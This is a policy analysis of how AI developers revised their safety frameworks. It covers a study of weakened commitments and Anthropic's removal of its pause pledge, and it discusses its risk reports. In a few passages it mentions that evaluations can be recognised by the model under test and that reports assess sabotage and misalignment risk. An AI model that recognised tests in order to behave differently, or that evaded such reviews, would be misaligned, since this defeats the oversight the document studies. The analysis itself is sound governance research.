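The fast microcomputer firms that Eisenhardt studied relied on current information and kept alternatives ready. Their example could support a more hopeful prediction, that AI developers will be safer if they replace long-term plans with constant monitoring. They would also keep several responses ready and release new versions in stages, as Mozilla did with Firefox. They might catch a dangerous fault within days, while a slower company might not find it until its annual review.

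Research on organisations that run hazardous operations with few accidents also gives some support. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) reports that these organisations can sometimes stay safe even when their equipment is unreliable, provided they know its limits and actively manage them. They share responsibility for safety widely but make clear who takes each decision. Staff can object, or refuse to go ahead, when they foresee a failure. The paper warns against treating a safety culture as a component a company can install, because a culture only makes such actions easier and people still have to take them.

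The hopeful account predicts that the developers with the best monitoring will find serious faults before outsiders do, and that their revised frameworks will be stricter or more precise. It is wrong if those developers weaken their requirements as often as others, or if outsiders keep finding the worst faults first. Frequent revisions and regular reports would fit either account, but removing numbers from a framework without replacing them, abandoning resource pledges and finishing security projects late would count against the hopeful one.

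Its weakest point is the quality of the information. Zap's executives checked orders every day, and orders are easy to count. A developer that monitors its models every day may be relying on tests that miss what matters, or that the model can recognise as tests. Some safeguards also have to be started before monitoring detects a problem. If a company begins a three-year security programme only after discovering that someone has stolen a model, it is too late to prevent the theft.

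### How to tell learning from drift

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applies the sociologist Diane Vaughan's work on the space shuttle Challenger to AI developers. Before Challenger broke apart in 1986, engineers had seen hot gas erode the seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights. Each safe return made the erosion look more acceptable. Eventually, the engineers who wanted to postpone the launch had to prove it was unsafe, when its supporters should have had to prove it was safe. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. People's idea of what is normal changes gradually, so the process doesn't require anyone to knowingly break a rule.

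Barkett and colleagues identify four causes of this drift and argue that all are present at AI developers:

- pressure to release products
- confidence based on earlier successes
- divisions within a company that keep warnings from reaching the people who decide
- outside oversight that loses its independence

The second cause depends partly on speed. A company that releases four models a year without a disaster gets four apparent confirmations that its methods work, while a company that releases one model gets only one. If each release carries a 2 percent chance of disaster, a company has a 92 percent chance of getting through four releases without one, so it learns little about the risk from a year without a disaster.

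Barkett and colleagues chose three well-documented disasters, which can show how drift works but not how often it ends in an accident. They acknowledge this limit, and they also acknowledge that staff departures and revised frameworks are as consistent with learning as with drift. To tell the two apart, they propose looking at what prompts each revision. They would expect a company that is learning to change its rules after new safety information, and one that is drifting to change them after competitive events, such as a rival's release.

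This test is harder to apply in a fast industry because competitive events are so common. If rivals released important models at random, once a month on average, about 63 percent of revisions would come within a month after a release by chance alone. Researchers would have to show that the real proportion is higher. Even then, some of those revisions could be responses to new safety information in a rival's release.

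The content of a revision and the company's explanation for it can therefore also help distinguish learning from drift. Barkett and colleagues expect drift to make wording more permissive, and learning to make capability thresholds stronger or more carefully qualified. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) suggests that companies publish a log of changes with their reasons, so that outsiders can judge whether a company has learned something or weakened its commitment. *Silent Revision* separates weakened commitments that companies announced from those they did not. An unannounced change is harder to explain as learning, because a company with good safety reasons would normally want to give them.

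### Evidence from people who do the work

More direct evidence comes from people who work on AI in companies. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. "Responsible AI" covers fairness, privacy and transparency as well as safety. More than 120 of the studies reported that companies often gave this work lower priority than other AI development. In some studies, participants said short deadlines left them time for only superficial bias checks. Other participants had trouble keeping documentation up to date while models changed quickly.

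Yet Deng and colleagues also found clear progress as AI sped up. Before 2022, few practitioners knew about software tools for testing fairness, but later studies found many using and adapting them. Some companies began to include good documentation in their staff's performance targets, and more had formal internal policies. Large companies with dedicated teams found the work easier than start-ups did. A fast-changing industry can therefore develop routine safety work, at least when the tools are cheap and a single team can use them.

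The review can't show how much of the low priority is due to speed, because it describes companies as both profit-driven and fast-paced and does not compare faster companies with slower ones. Most of the studies relied on interviews, and interviewees may blame deadlines for undone work that their managers would not have funded anyway. Much of the research concerned bias in ordinary AI products, where a company can often correct a mistake after release. It is weaker evidence about whether a developer will finish an expensive security programme before its models need it.

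### Limits of applying this research to AI

The management studies behind the five predictions measured commercial results rather than safety. None of the companies studied sold a product that could do much of the work of designing its successor.

The number of AI developers is also small. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. With so few, a change of leadership at one company or a single new law could make a prediction look right or wrong. The companies watch each other, so if five of them drop the same promise, they may not have decided independently.

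Management studies usually measure how the average company performs, but for some dangers the least careful company matters most. If five developers each have an independent 90 percent chance of keeping an essential safeguard in place, the chance that all five do so is only 59 percent. A practice could improve the average developer's safety and still leave a serious risk if one developer did not adopt it.

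The fast computer firms could also learn from failure. When a product sold badly, the company could try again, and if it closed, its competitors could study what went wrong. After Challenger and the 737 MAX crashes, investigators found the causes, and NASA and Boeing made changes. Barkett and colleagues warn that a large enough AI failure might be impossible to recover from, or too hard to understand to learn from. Safeguards against such a failure have to work the first time, so Eisenhardt's method of acting quickly and correcting mistakes later would not be enough.

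## What has happened to AI developers' published safety commitments?

Developers publish each new version of their safety frameworks, and web archives keep many of the old ones, so outsiders can compare versions to see which promises changed. Louis Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute did this for most of the industry in *Silent Revision*, completed in September 2026. The results partly test two predictions: that developers will revise their frameworks more and more often, and that they will drop numbers and dates first.

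### Tracing 710 commitments

Twelve developers had published frameworks. Five of them, including Amazon and Nvidia, had never issued a second version. The other seven were Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the South Korean internet company Naver. Together they had revised their frameworks nineteen times, and Zhu traced twelve of those revisions commitment by commitment.

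Zhu counted as a commitment any statement in which a company binds itself to a practice, whether it says "must" or only "may". Zhu checked each commitment in the older version against the newer one and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. Zhu also recorded new commitments. The full list has 710 entries, about 536 from older versions and the rest new. A commitment that appeared in several successive versions counts more than once.

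A change was material if it altered what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who has to act, how strong the obligation is, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a test result. If a commitment became stricter in one way and looser in another, Zhu counted it as weakened.

Companies materially changed 306 existing commitments, and weakened, removed or relocated 230 of them (75 percent). The share is 70 percent without the 54 changes that went in both directions, and between 67 and 78 percent when any single developer is left out.

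Companies weakened, removed or relocated about 43 percent of the 536 older commitments, left another 43 percent materially unchanged and strengthened the remaining 14 percent. The 75 percent figure excludes the unchanged commitments and 173 new ones. Including the new ones brings weakenings down to 48 percent of all material changes. All of these figures weight commitments equally, so a new rule about record-keeping can offset a lost promise to keep a dangerous model off the market.

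### Changes at five developers

The revisions differed a great deal. The last column of the table gives the share of material changes that a reader could not clearly identify from the company's own account of the revision.

| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Not clearly identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 to April 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind, February to September 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
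| Google DeepMind, September 2025 to April 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Meta, February 2025 to April 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Microsoft, February 2025 to February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 | No account |
| xAI, August to December 2025 | 1 | 3 | 5 | No account |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | No account |

In its first framework, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" when it released models, so that outsiders could help test them. The April 2025 version has only a clause on outside evaluation that leaves the decision to OpenAI. OpenAI published a list of twelve changes with that version, but the list did not include this one.

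Google DeepMind changed the threshold at which it considers AI to be speeding up AI research, and announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. The old threshold applied if a model "can or has been used" to speed up AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". The new one, in effect since September 2025, applies once a model "has been used" in this way and progress is accelerating from "historical rates".

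Under Zhu's rules, losing an example introduced by "e.g." is not a material change, so the removal of "2x" might not count by itself. But the revision also removed the fixed comparison period and the word "can", which were part of the threshold itself. Without "can", the threshold applies only after a model has sped up research, which leaves less time to prepare safeguards. The "2x" figure would also have been useful by late 2026, because DeepMind's current text does not specify whether a near-doubling like the one METR estimated at Anthropic would be "substantial".

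xAI also dropped a number. Its December 2025 framework allowed a model's release only if its dishonesty rate on a test called MASK was below one in two. This was an undemanding limit, but anyone with the test results could check it. The June 2026 version says instead that xAI will judge whether each risk is acceptable. Naver had aimed to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if their performance increased sixfold, and it removed both figures in July 2026.

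These cases fit the prediction that companies drop numbers and dates first, and Zhu reports that companies repeatedly removed figures from their commitments about thresholds and triggers. However, Zhu did not sort the commitments into precise and vague ones, so we can't tell from the study whether the precise ones fared worse. Microsoft kept a numerical deadline but loosened it, from discussing improvements to its framework every six months to doing so at least every twelve.

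The April 2026 revisions by DeepMind and Meta are the main exceptions to the general weakening. Both companies strengthened more commitments than they weakened, though Meta did so by a small margin. Meta also added 57 commitments, a third of all the new ones in the study. But it changed its response to a model that reaches its "high" risk threshold from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

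### What companies disclosed about their revisions

Most developers publish some account of a revision, such as a list of changes or a blog post. Zhu checked whether someone who read only this account would learn that a particular commitment had changed and in which direction. The eight revisions with an account contained 392 material changes and, on a strict reading, this person could not identify 64 percent of them.

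The strict figure includes 34 percent that the company partly announced, usually by naming the kind of commitment but not how it had changed. Microsoft, for example, said it was "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations" without saying that the reviews would be less frequent. The unidentified share falls to 30 percent on a lenient reading that accepts these partial announcements. Neither figure includes xAI because it published no account of any of its four revisions.

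On the strict reading, companies did not identify 70 percent of weakenings, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. A gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance if all the changes were independent, but changes in the same revision are not independent. There were also only 54 strengthenings, two of them at OpenAI. On the lenient reading, the figures are nearly equal, at 33 percent for weakenings and 30 percent for strengthenings. Companies therefore seem to mention weakenings about as often as strengthenings, but are less likely to make clear that a change is a weakening.

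Zhu considers two explanations from the sociology of organisations. The staff who write a change log may describe a revision by theme and overlook individual commitments, which would cause omissions but not favour good news. Or a company may present itself favourably to outsiders while loosening its rules in practice. The strict figures fit the second explanation better. Zhu does not infer intent, since the people who write these accounts may just be enthusiastic about the new measures.

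Zhu also suggests that companies identify more changes when they list more items separately, and contrasts OpenAI's twelve items with Microsoft's six. But OpenAI had made twice as many changes, so both companies listed about two items for every seven changes. Microsoft still left far more changes unidentified, so the items' content probably matters at least as much as their number.

In nine cases a developer replaced a file without giving it a new version number. Most of these replacements only corrected details such as punctuation or the spelling of a name. But Meta's March 2025 replacement narrowed the scope of its whole framework, which had covered models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones available. Meta deleted the words "match or", so the framework no longer covered a model that only equalled its best rivals.

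### How reliable is the coding?

Zhu was the only human who coded the commitments, and also wrote the coding rules and had a hypothesis to test. A Claude model made the first pass. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually and checked 45 of the others, changing one. The model later repeated the coding three times without seeing the earlier codes, and Zhu re-examined all 249 entries on which any run disagreed. New copies of the model then coded those entries, again without seeing the earlier codes, and Zhu changed 37 more as a result. Finally, two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 entries.

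Zhu measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two other models agreed with Zhu at 0.92 or higher on whether a change was material and what kind of change it was, but at only about 0.60 on whether the company had announced it. Researchers usually require at least 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. The finding that most changes weakened the commitments is therefore more reliable than the findings about disclosure.

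The re-examination lowered the share of unidentified changes from 53 to 30 percent on the lenient reading, but only from 67 to 64 percent on the strict reading. It lowered the share of weakenings only from 77 to 75 percent. A different human coder could plausibly shift the lenient figure again.

Models from one family may also make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent people. Anthropic makes all of these models and is one of the companies in the study. There is no obvious sign of bias in Anthropic's favour, since its two traced revisions had a higher share of weakenings than average.

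### Two other assessments

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues at the organisation SaferAI scored the twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

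Low scores are partly to be expected, because nuclear power and aviation took decades to develop their methods. Stelling and colleagues also scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was or whether the company kept it. Still, some gaps are hard to blame on fast-changing technology, because a company can appoint a risk officer or set up an audit without knowing what next year's models will be able to do. The median score for a dedicated executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

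Speed is a more plausible reason for another gap, the vagueness of risk limits. Every company scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. Precise limits are difficult to set for abilities that no model has yet shown. But vague wording also gives a company more freedom, which would be attractive however fast the industry changed.

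The scores describe the frameworks at one moment, and by early July 2026 every developer in Zhu's group of seven except OpenAI had issued a new version. A company with a high score can also have made many weakenings. The share of weakenings is a poor way to rank how safe companies are, because Anthropic had the most detailed framework and so the most to weaken, while Amazon weakened nothing because it never revised its framework.

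Another assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), graded nine companies on 37 indicators using evidence collected up to June 3. The seven outside reviewers who assigned the grades concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models approached specified danger levels. Some companies had made the pledge depend on their competitors' actions. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), an interview about the index that NPR stations carried on July 7, reported that leading developers had "quietly backed away" from some safety protocols.

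A promise to pause if danger reaches a certain level is an if-then commitment, so this finding counts against the prediction that if-then commitments would last longer than pledges of resources. The finding does not cover what happened to the resource pledges.

The grades on the Future of Life Institute's scorecard were mostly poor, but not all of them fell. Anthropic kept its C+ from winter 2025 and DeepMind kept its C. OpenAI fell from C+ to C and xAI from D to F, while Meta rose from D to D+. Reviewers praised Meta for describing risks in more detail, and DeepMind for covering manipulation, misalignment and models used inside the company. This fits Zhu's finding that Meta and DeepMind added many commitments in April 2026, even though both had weakened their pause pledges.

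The institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risks, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several of the reviewers share its concerns. The reviewers could choose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't recalculate the results as they can Zhu's. Mistral, which received an F, told Axios that the method penalises companies that publish their models for others to adapt. These objections affect the grades more than the finding about pause pledges, which anyone can check against the published frameworks.

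Developers made some of these changes openly. Meta's change log shows the old and new responses to its "high" threshold side by side. OpenAI listed a new clause that lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. By contrast, DeepMind's announcement of its September 2025 framework did not clearly identify any of the 17 weakenings that Zhu found.

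### Did commitments weaken more as AI sped up?

The share of weakenings fell over time, although it might have grown if faster progress makes companies loosen their promises. Zhu compared the six revisions published before January 1, 2026, when a California law on safety frameworks took effect, with the six published after. The date also roughly separates slower from faster progress, since METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration covers the period from October 2025. Weakenings made up 113 of 144 changes to existing commitments in the earlier revisions (78 percent) and 117 of 162 in the later ones (72 percent).

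The share did not rise, but twelve revisions are too few to show that speed had no effect. Chance could explain a difference of six percentage points even if all 306 changes were independent. But one decision by a company's leaders can change dozens of commitments at once, so the effective sample size is closer to twelve than to 306.

The two periods also contain different companies. OpenAI appears only in the earlier period, and Meta, Microsoft and Naver only in the later one. Only DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic appear in both. The share of changes that weakened commitments fell from 74 to 38 percent at DeepMind, but rose from 59 to 71 percent at xAI and from 82 to 93 percent at Anthropic. Without Anthropic, the overall share falls from 76 to 60 percent. One large revision can therefore change the apparent trend considerably.

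Although their share gives a different impression, the traced weakenings arrived nearly three times as fast in 2026, because the earlier revisions appeared over more than fourteen months and the later ones over about five. But Meta and Microsoft had published their first frameworks only in February 2025 and would probably have revised them about a year later however fast AI progressed. The Future of Life Institute also notes that companies were updating their frameworks as US and EU legal deadlines approached.

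The publication dates Zhu collected also show that revisions have become more frequent at some developers but not all. The intervals between DeepMind's revisions shortened from 263 days to 230 and then 207, and Anthropic's became much shorter in 2026. xAI's main revisions followed intervals of 181, 132 and 182 days, with no clear trend. OpenAI replaced its first framework after sixteen months. It had not replaced the second by September 2026, nearly seventeen months after publishing it, although it had released GPT-5 in the meantime and published a separate governance framework in May 2026.

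These dates give mixed support to the prediction that intervals will shorten, and Microsoft's decision to discuss its framework less often counts against it. Other causes could also explain the dates. xAI issued its December 2025 version two days before the California law took effect, which suggests that the law influenced the timing more than any new model did.

### Weakening or learning?

Zhu recorded whether a company's obligations became stronger or weaker, not whether its models became more dangerous. If a company dropped a test after finding that it didn't work, Zhu's rules would still class the change as a weakening unless the company adopted an equivalent test.

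Meta's change at its "high" threshold could be read as either strengthening or weakening its commitment. Under the old framework, staff already had to reduce the risk to a moderate level, so "Do not release" was perhaps never meant to be permanent. The new framework allows release only with strong evidence that the safeguards withstand deliberate attacks and bring the risk down to that level. This is a clearer standard of proof, but it also makes release the expected outcome. Zhu coded the change as going in both directions and therefore counted it as a weakening.

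A company may also continue a safety practice for a time after weakening its promise to do so. OpenAI stopped promising to enable outside research and government access, but it evidently continued outside testing. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers ranked it first for risk assessment in 2026, partly because it worked with a variety of external testers. But OpenAI can now end this testing without breaking its framework, and it may be most tempted to do so when a test would delay an important release.

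Barkett and colleagues distinguish learning from drift by what prompts a revision, and some of the new clauses refer directly to competition. OpenAI's clause lets it adjust safeguards depending on what another developer releases. DeepMind's September 2025 framework lets the company consider how much risk a model adds beyond its competitors' models when deciding whether to deploy it. Such clauses could weaken safeguards in a slow industry too, but companies have more occasions to use them in a fast one.

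One argument for these clauses is that a single developer's restrictions may prevent little harm if an equally dangerous model is already available without safeguards. But several companies can each use the others to justify relaxing their own safeguards, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that measuring risk against competitors could lower standards across the industry. OpenAI's change is more clearly a response to competition than to new evidence about which safeguards work.

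A company that has learned something can usually explain what it learned. Naver announced that it had replaced its performance trigger with separate criteria for a system's context, use and impact, which gives outsiders a reason they can question. DeepMind did not explain why it removed its comparison period. It may have found past rates of progress too hard to measure or wanted more discretion, and the published documents are consistent with both.

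## Why did Anthropic drop its pause commitment, and was speed the reason?

Anthropic has revised its safety framework more often than DeepMind and explained the revisions in more detail. In September 2023 it became the first company to publish such a framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The best-known part was a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models until the required safeguards were in place. Anthropic removed that promise in February 2026 and introduced regular reports and non-binding goals. It argued mainly that a pause by one company achieves little if competitors carry on. But its documents also show that the speed of AI progress made the old policy hard to follow.

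### Nine versions in less than three years

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a log of every revision since the first version.

| Version | Effective date | Days since previous version | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | – | First policy |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | 392 | New capability thresholds, less prescriptive rules on testing |
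| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | 167 | New weapons threshold, AI research threshold split in two |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | 44 | Fewer insiders covered by a security standard |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | 286 | Complete rewrite, pause commitment removed |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | 37 | AI research threshold clarified |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | 27 | More power for an oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
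| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | 27 | A weapons threshold revised |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | 43 | AI research threshold revised again, new rules for risk reports |

Only versions 2.0 and 3.0 were major rewrites, and the interval between rewrites grew from 392 days to 497. The intervals seem to shrink, from more than a year to about a month, only when smaller edits are counted. Some of the later edits corrected new text. Anthropic (2026) explains on its policy page that version 3.1 clarified two passages of version 3.0 that readers had found unclear.

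The monthly edits then stopped. On November 12, Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found nothing on the policy page later than the August risk report. Version 3.4 was by then 127 days old, and a week had passed since METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. The longest revision record in the industry therefore gives little support to the prediction that developers will make substantive revisions increasingly often.

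Version 2.2 changed only a footnote, but the change meant that a security standard called ASL-3 no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic put ASL-3 into effect the same month. It argued that the standard was mainly a response to users who trick a model into giving dangerous help, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to that risk.

In five of the eight revisions, Anthropic changed its threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. It added the threshold in version 2.0, split it in 2.1, merged it again in 3.0, clarified it in 3.1 and revised it in 3.4, where it admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A company will struggle to commit in advance to a response to fast progress if it has trouble defining what counts as fast.

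### How speed affected the tests

With version 2.0, Anthropic published a review of how well it had followed the first policy. It had completed its most recent tests three days after the three-month limit. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and one set wasn't designed to show the required safety margin, which had to allow for a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic judged that each of these lapses had posed a minimal risk at most.

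After a three-day delay, which hardly mattered, Anthropic extended the interval between tests from three months to six. It had found that the shorter interval pushed its teams to test often when they could have been improving their methods. Anthropic chose better tests, which take longer to prepare, over the more frequent tests that faster progress calls for. A fourfold increase in scale would still require a test before the six months were over.

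Anthropic also removed the sixfold margin and a rule about using 1 percent of computing power to draw out a model's abilities. It explained that specific methods may become outdated as research advances, so here the company itself cited the pace of research as a reason. The removals fit the prediction that companies drop numbers first.

Under Anthropic's old policy, a model would cross the AI R&D-4 threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic would then have to write a detailed explanation of how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but added that ruling that out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like.

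Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold in version 3.0. It still recommends that the industry produce a similar argument at a higher threshold, but it no longer promises to do so itself. It had already begun writing reports on the risk of sabotage by its strongest models, so it did not abandon the subject. But the change is evidence against the prediction that if-then commitments will last longer than other promises, because Anthropic rewrote the rule just as its models approached the threshold.

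Biology provides the most direct evidence that speed was a problem. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) explained that its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low. But these tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, especially because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

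### What Anthropic had promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The policy grouped these safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic specified ASL-3 in detail but could not yet say what models several generations away would need. It therefore left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, which meant it had promised to wait for safeguards it had not yet designed.

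The promise also had an escape clause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, traces how it changed between versions. In version 1.0, the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 made it much broader. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections, though it would then press the US government to regulate.

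Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic itself will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, while the more demanding measures are now recommendations for the industry. They include Security Level 4, one level below the SL5 standard discussed earlier, which is meant to stop states from stealing models.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both limited to models that cross the AI research threshold. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, which Anthropic would then have to match. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that several actors can build powerful AI. If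 he is right, and if American developers are seldom more than a few months apart, the first situation will rarely arise.

### From fixed promises to rolling plans

The new policy has two main parts. The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals that Anthropic updates and grades itself on. In risk reports, due every three to six months, Anthropic estimates how dangerous its models are and explains why it continues to develop them. This closely matches the predicted move from distant promises to regular reports and revisable goals.

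The comparison with the oil companies is imperfect, because their plans lost detail while Anthropic's gained some. Anthropic's old promises about ASL-4 had no dates and little content, but its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records a specific goal, set in February 2026. Anthropic aimed to find ways around its own chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. It reported completing the goal on October 6, 2026, ahead of the January 1, 2027 deadline. That October it also set a deadline of January 15, 2027, for a policy framework on the pace of AI development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

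Anthropic can meet a goal on its roadmap without having the protection that its old policy would have required. One early goal was to launch ambitious research projects on security. Anthropic reported in April that it had launched them and replaced the goal with more detailed ones. Launching a project takes weeks, but the protection it is meant to produce may take years. A company can therefore meet most of its roadmap goals on time while its slowest safeguards fall further behind its models.

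Anthropic has promised to try not to lower its goals simply because it can't meet them. It hopes public goals will force different parts of the company to cooperate on work that can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities". But the goals aren't binding, and the company decides whether it has met them.

### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic's main argument is that catastrophic risk depends on what all AI developers do. If it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do useful safety research. It conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

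The argument assumes that a company has to stay near the front to influence safety, which Anthropic's own theory partly contradicts. Amodei believes that other companies copy Anthropic's safety practices because they compete for the same employees and customers. He adds in a footnote that this works to some extent even for a company that isn't in the lead. Competitors might also copy a pause, although they would give up far more by doing so than by copying a test.

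Williams and Freund report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, emphasised how demanding the safeguards were and what incentives the old policy created. Meeting ASL-3 had taken great effort, and Karnofsky considered some higher security standards, such as SL5, impossible at present. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because that would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. This could mislead readers about the risk.

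Anthropic's third reason was political. It had hoped governments would act once models reached dangerous levels, but found that policymakers had come to put competitiveness and growth first. Williams and Freund reply that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for it.

Anthropic did not list commercial pressure among its reasons. But commercial pressure is hard to separate from the argument about competitors, because a company that falls behind loses customers as well as influence over safety.

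### Was dropping the promise better than breaking it?

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but became more positive as they studied it. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the commitment and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the commitment and use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk. They preferred the third option, which was to drop the commitment openly and add other measures. They also pointed out that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place.

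They still thought the change made it more likely that Anthropic would release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a costly and therefore credible warning, and might have prompted others to act. A report in which Anthropic called the risk unacceptable but justified the release would have much less effect. But they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause. They were more worried that other companies would use the update as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding new reports or goals.

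The writer Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he objected that Anthropic had broken promises that many people relied on when making important decisions. The escape clause is only a partial defence, because Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic gave the impression that the commitment was binding and did not correct it. Someone who joined Anthropic because of the pause commitment would have had to notice a footnote to know how conditional it was.

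Their list of options is also incomplete, as they seem to recognise. They suggest that Anthropic could have promised to assign a minimum number of staff to its safety goals, or required its board to approve the release of especially capable models. Neither measure would have put the company far behind its competitors. If competition were the only obstacle, Anthropic could have made such promises when it dropped the pause.

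### The first two risk reports

Anthropic published its first risk report with version 3.0 and its second on August 14, 2026, within the six-month limit. Outside reviewers soon disagreed with parts of both reports. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the first report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to change the public version after the review.

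The August report was 186 pages long and covered February to July. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary for security specialists, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the filters against chemical and biological misuse. Its best task-based tests of research ability had become too easy to be informative. These disclosures are useful, and readers might not have learned this information under a policy that only required Anthropic to say whether a model had crossed a threshold.

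Its account of acceleration was less candid. The public report put the speed-up below twofold, while the private version left open the possibility that it was higher. Brinsa adds that Anthropic's private central estimate was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low. METR, whose own figure was 1.97, concluded that the public report understated the acceleration and that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the July models had not crossed the threshold.

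No measure of AI progress can reliably distinguish 1.97 from 2, so both sides have a point. The disagreement supports Anthropic's complaint that thresholds are ambiguous. It also shows that a company can use that ambiguity to choose the more reassuring of two defensible answers.

METR published its correction on November 5, twelve weeks after the report. Anthropic did not have to seek this review, since outside review is required only when a report covers a model past the AI research threshold and leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review, but Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August report.

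The terms of outside review also varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, but made no redactions. For the review of acceleration, METR saw much more internal data, subject to the redactions described earlier.

### Anthropic meets its threshold

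Anthropic next discussed acceleration in documents for investors, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. In its October 26 filing, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2, it added that this had already happened and that it might "imminently meet" its threshold. On November 10, it said it had met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

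The threshold requires twice the normal rate of progress. If AI systems normally become nine times more powerful in a year, measured by computing power and efficiency together, doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, which would make them 81 times more powerful (9 × 9). It must also be plausible that AI's contribution to research explains much of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

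Anthropic can declare the threshold met if it either observes or expects this rate. The filing relied partly on expectations; a document dated November 9 had concluded, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold. Counting expected acceleration gives a company more time to prepare safeguards than DeepMind's revised threshold, which applies only after a speed-up. But outsiders can't check an expectation, and Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected.

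Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop. Its policy calls for security research, systematic checks of its models' behaviour, centralised records of critical development work, and risk reports with outside review. Anthropic recommends that the industry have security roughly equal to Security Level 4 at this threshold, but it does not promise to reach that level alone.

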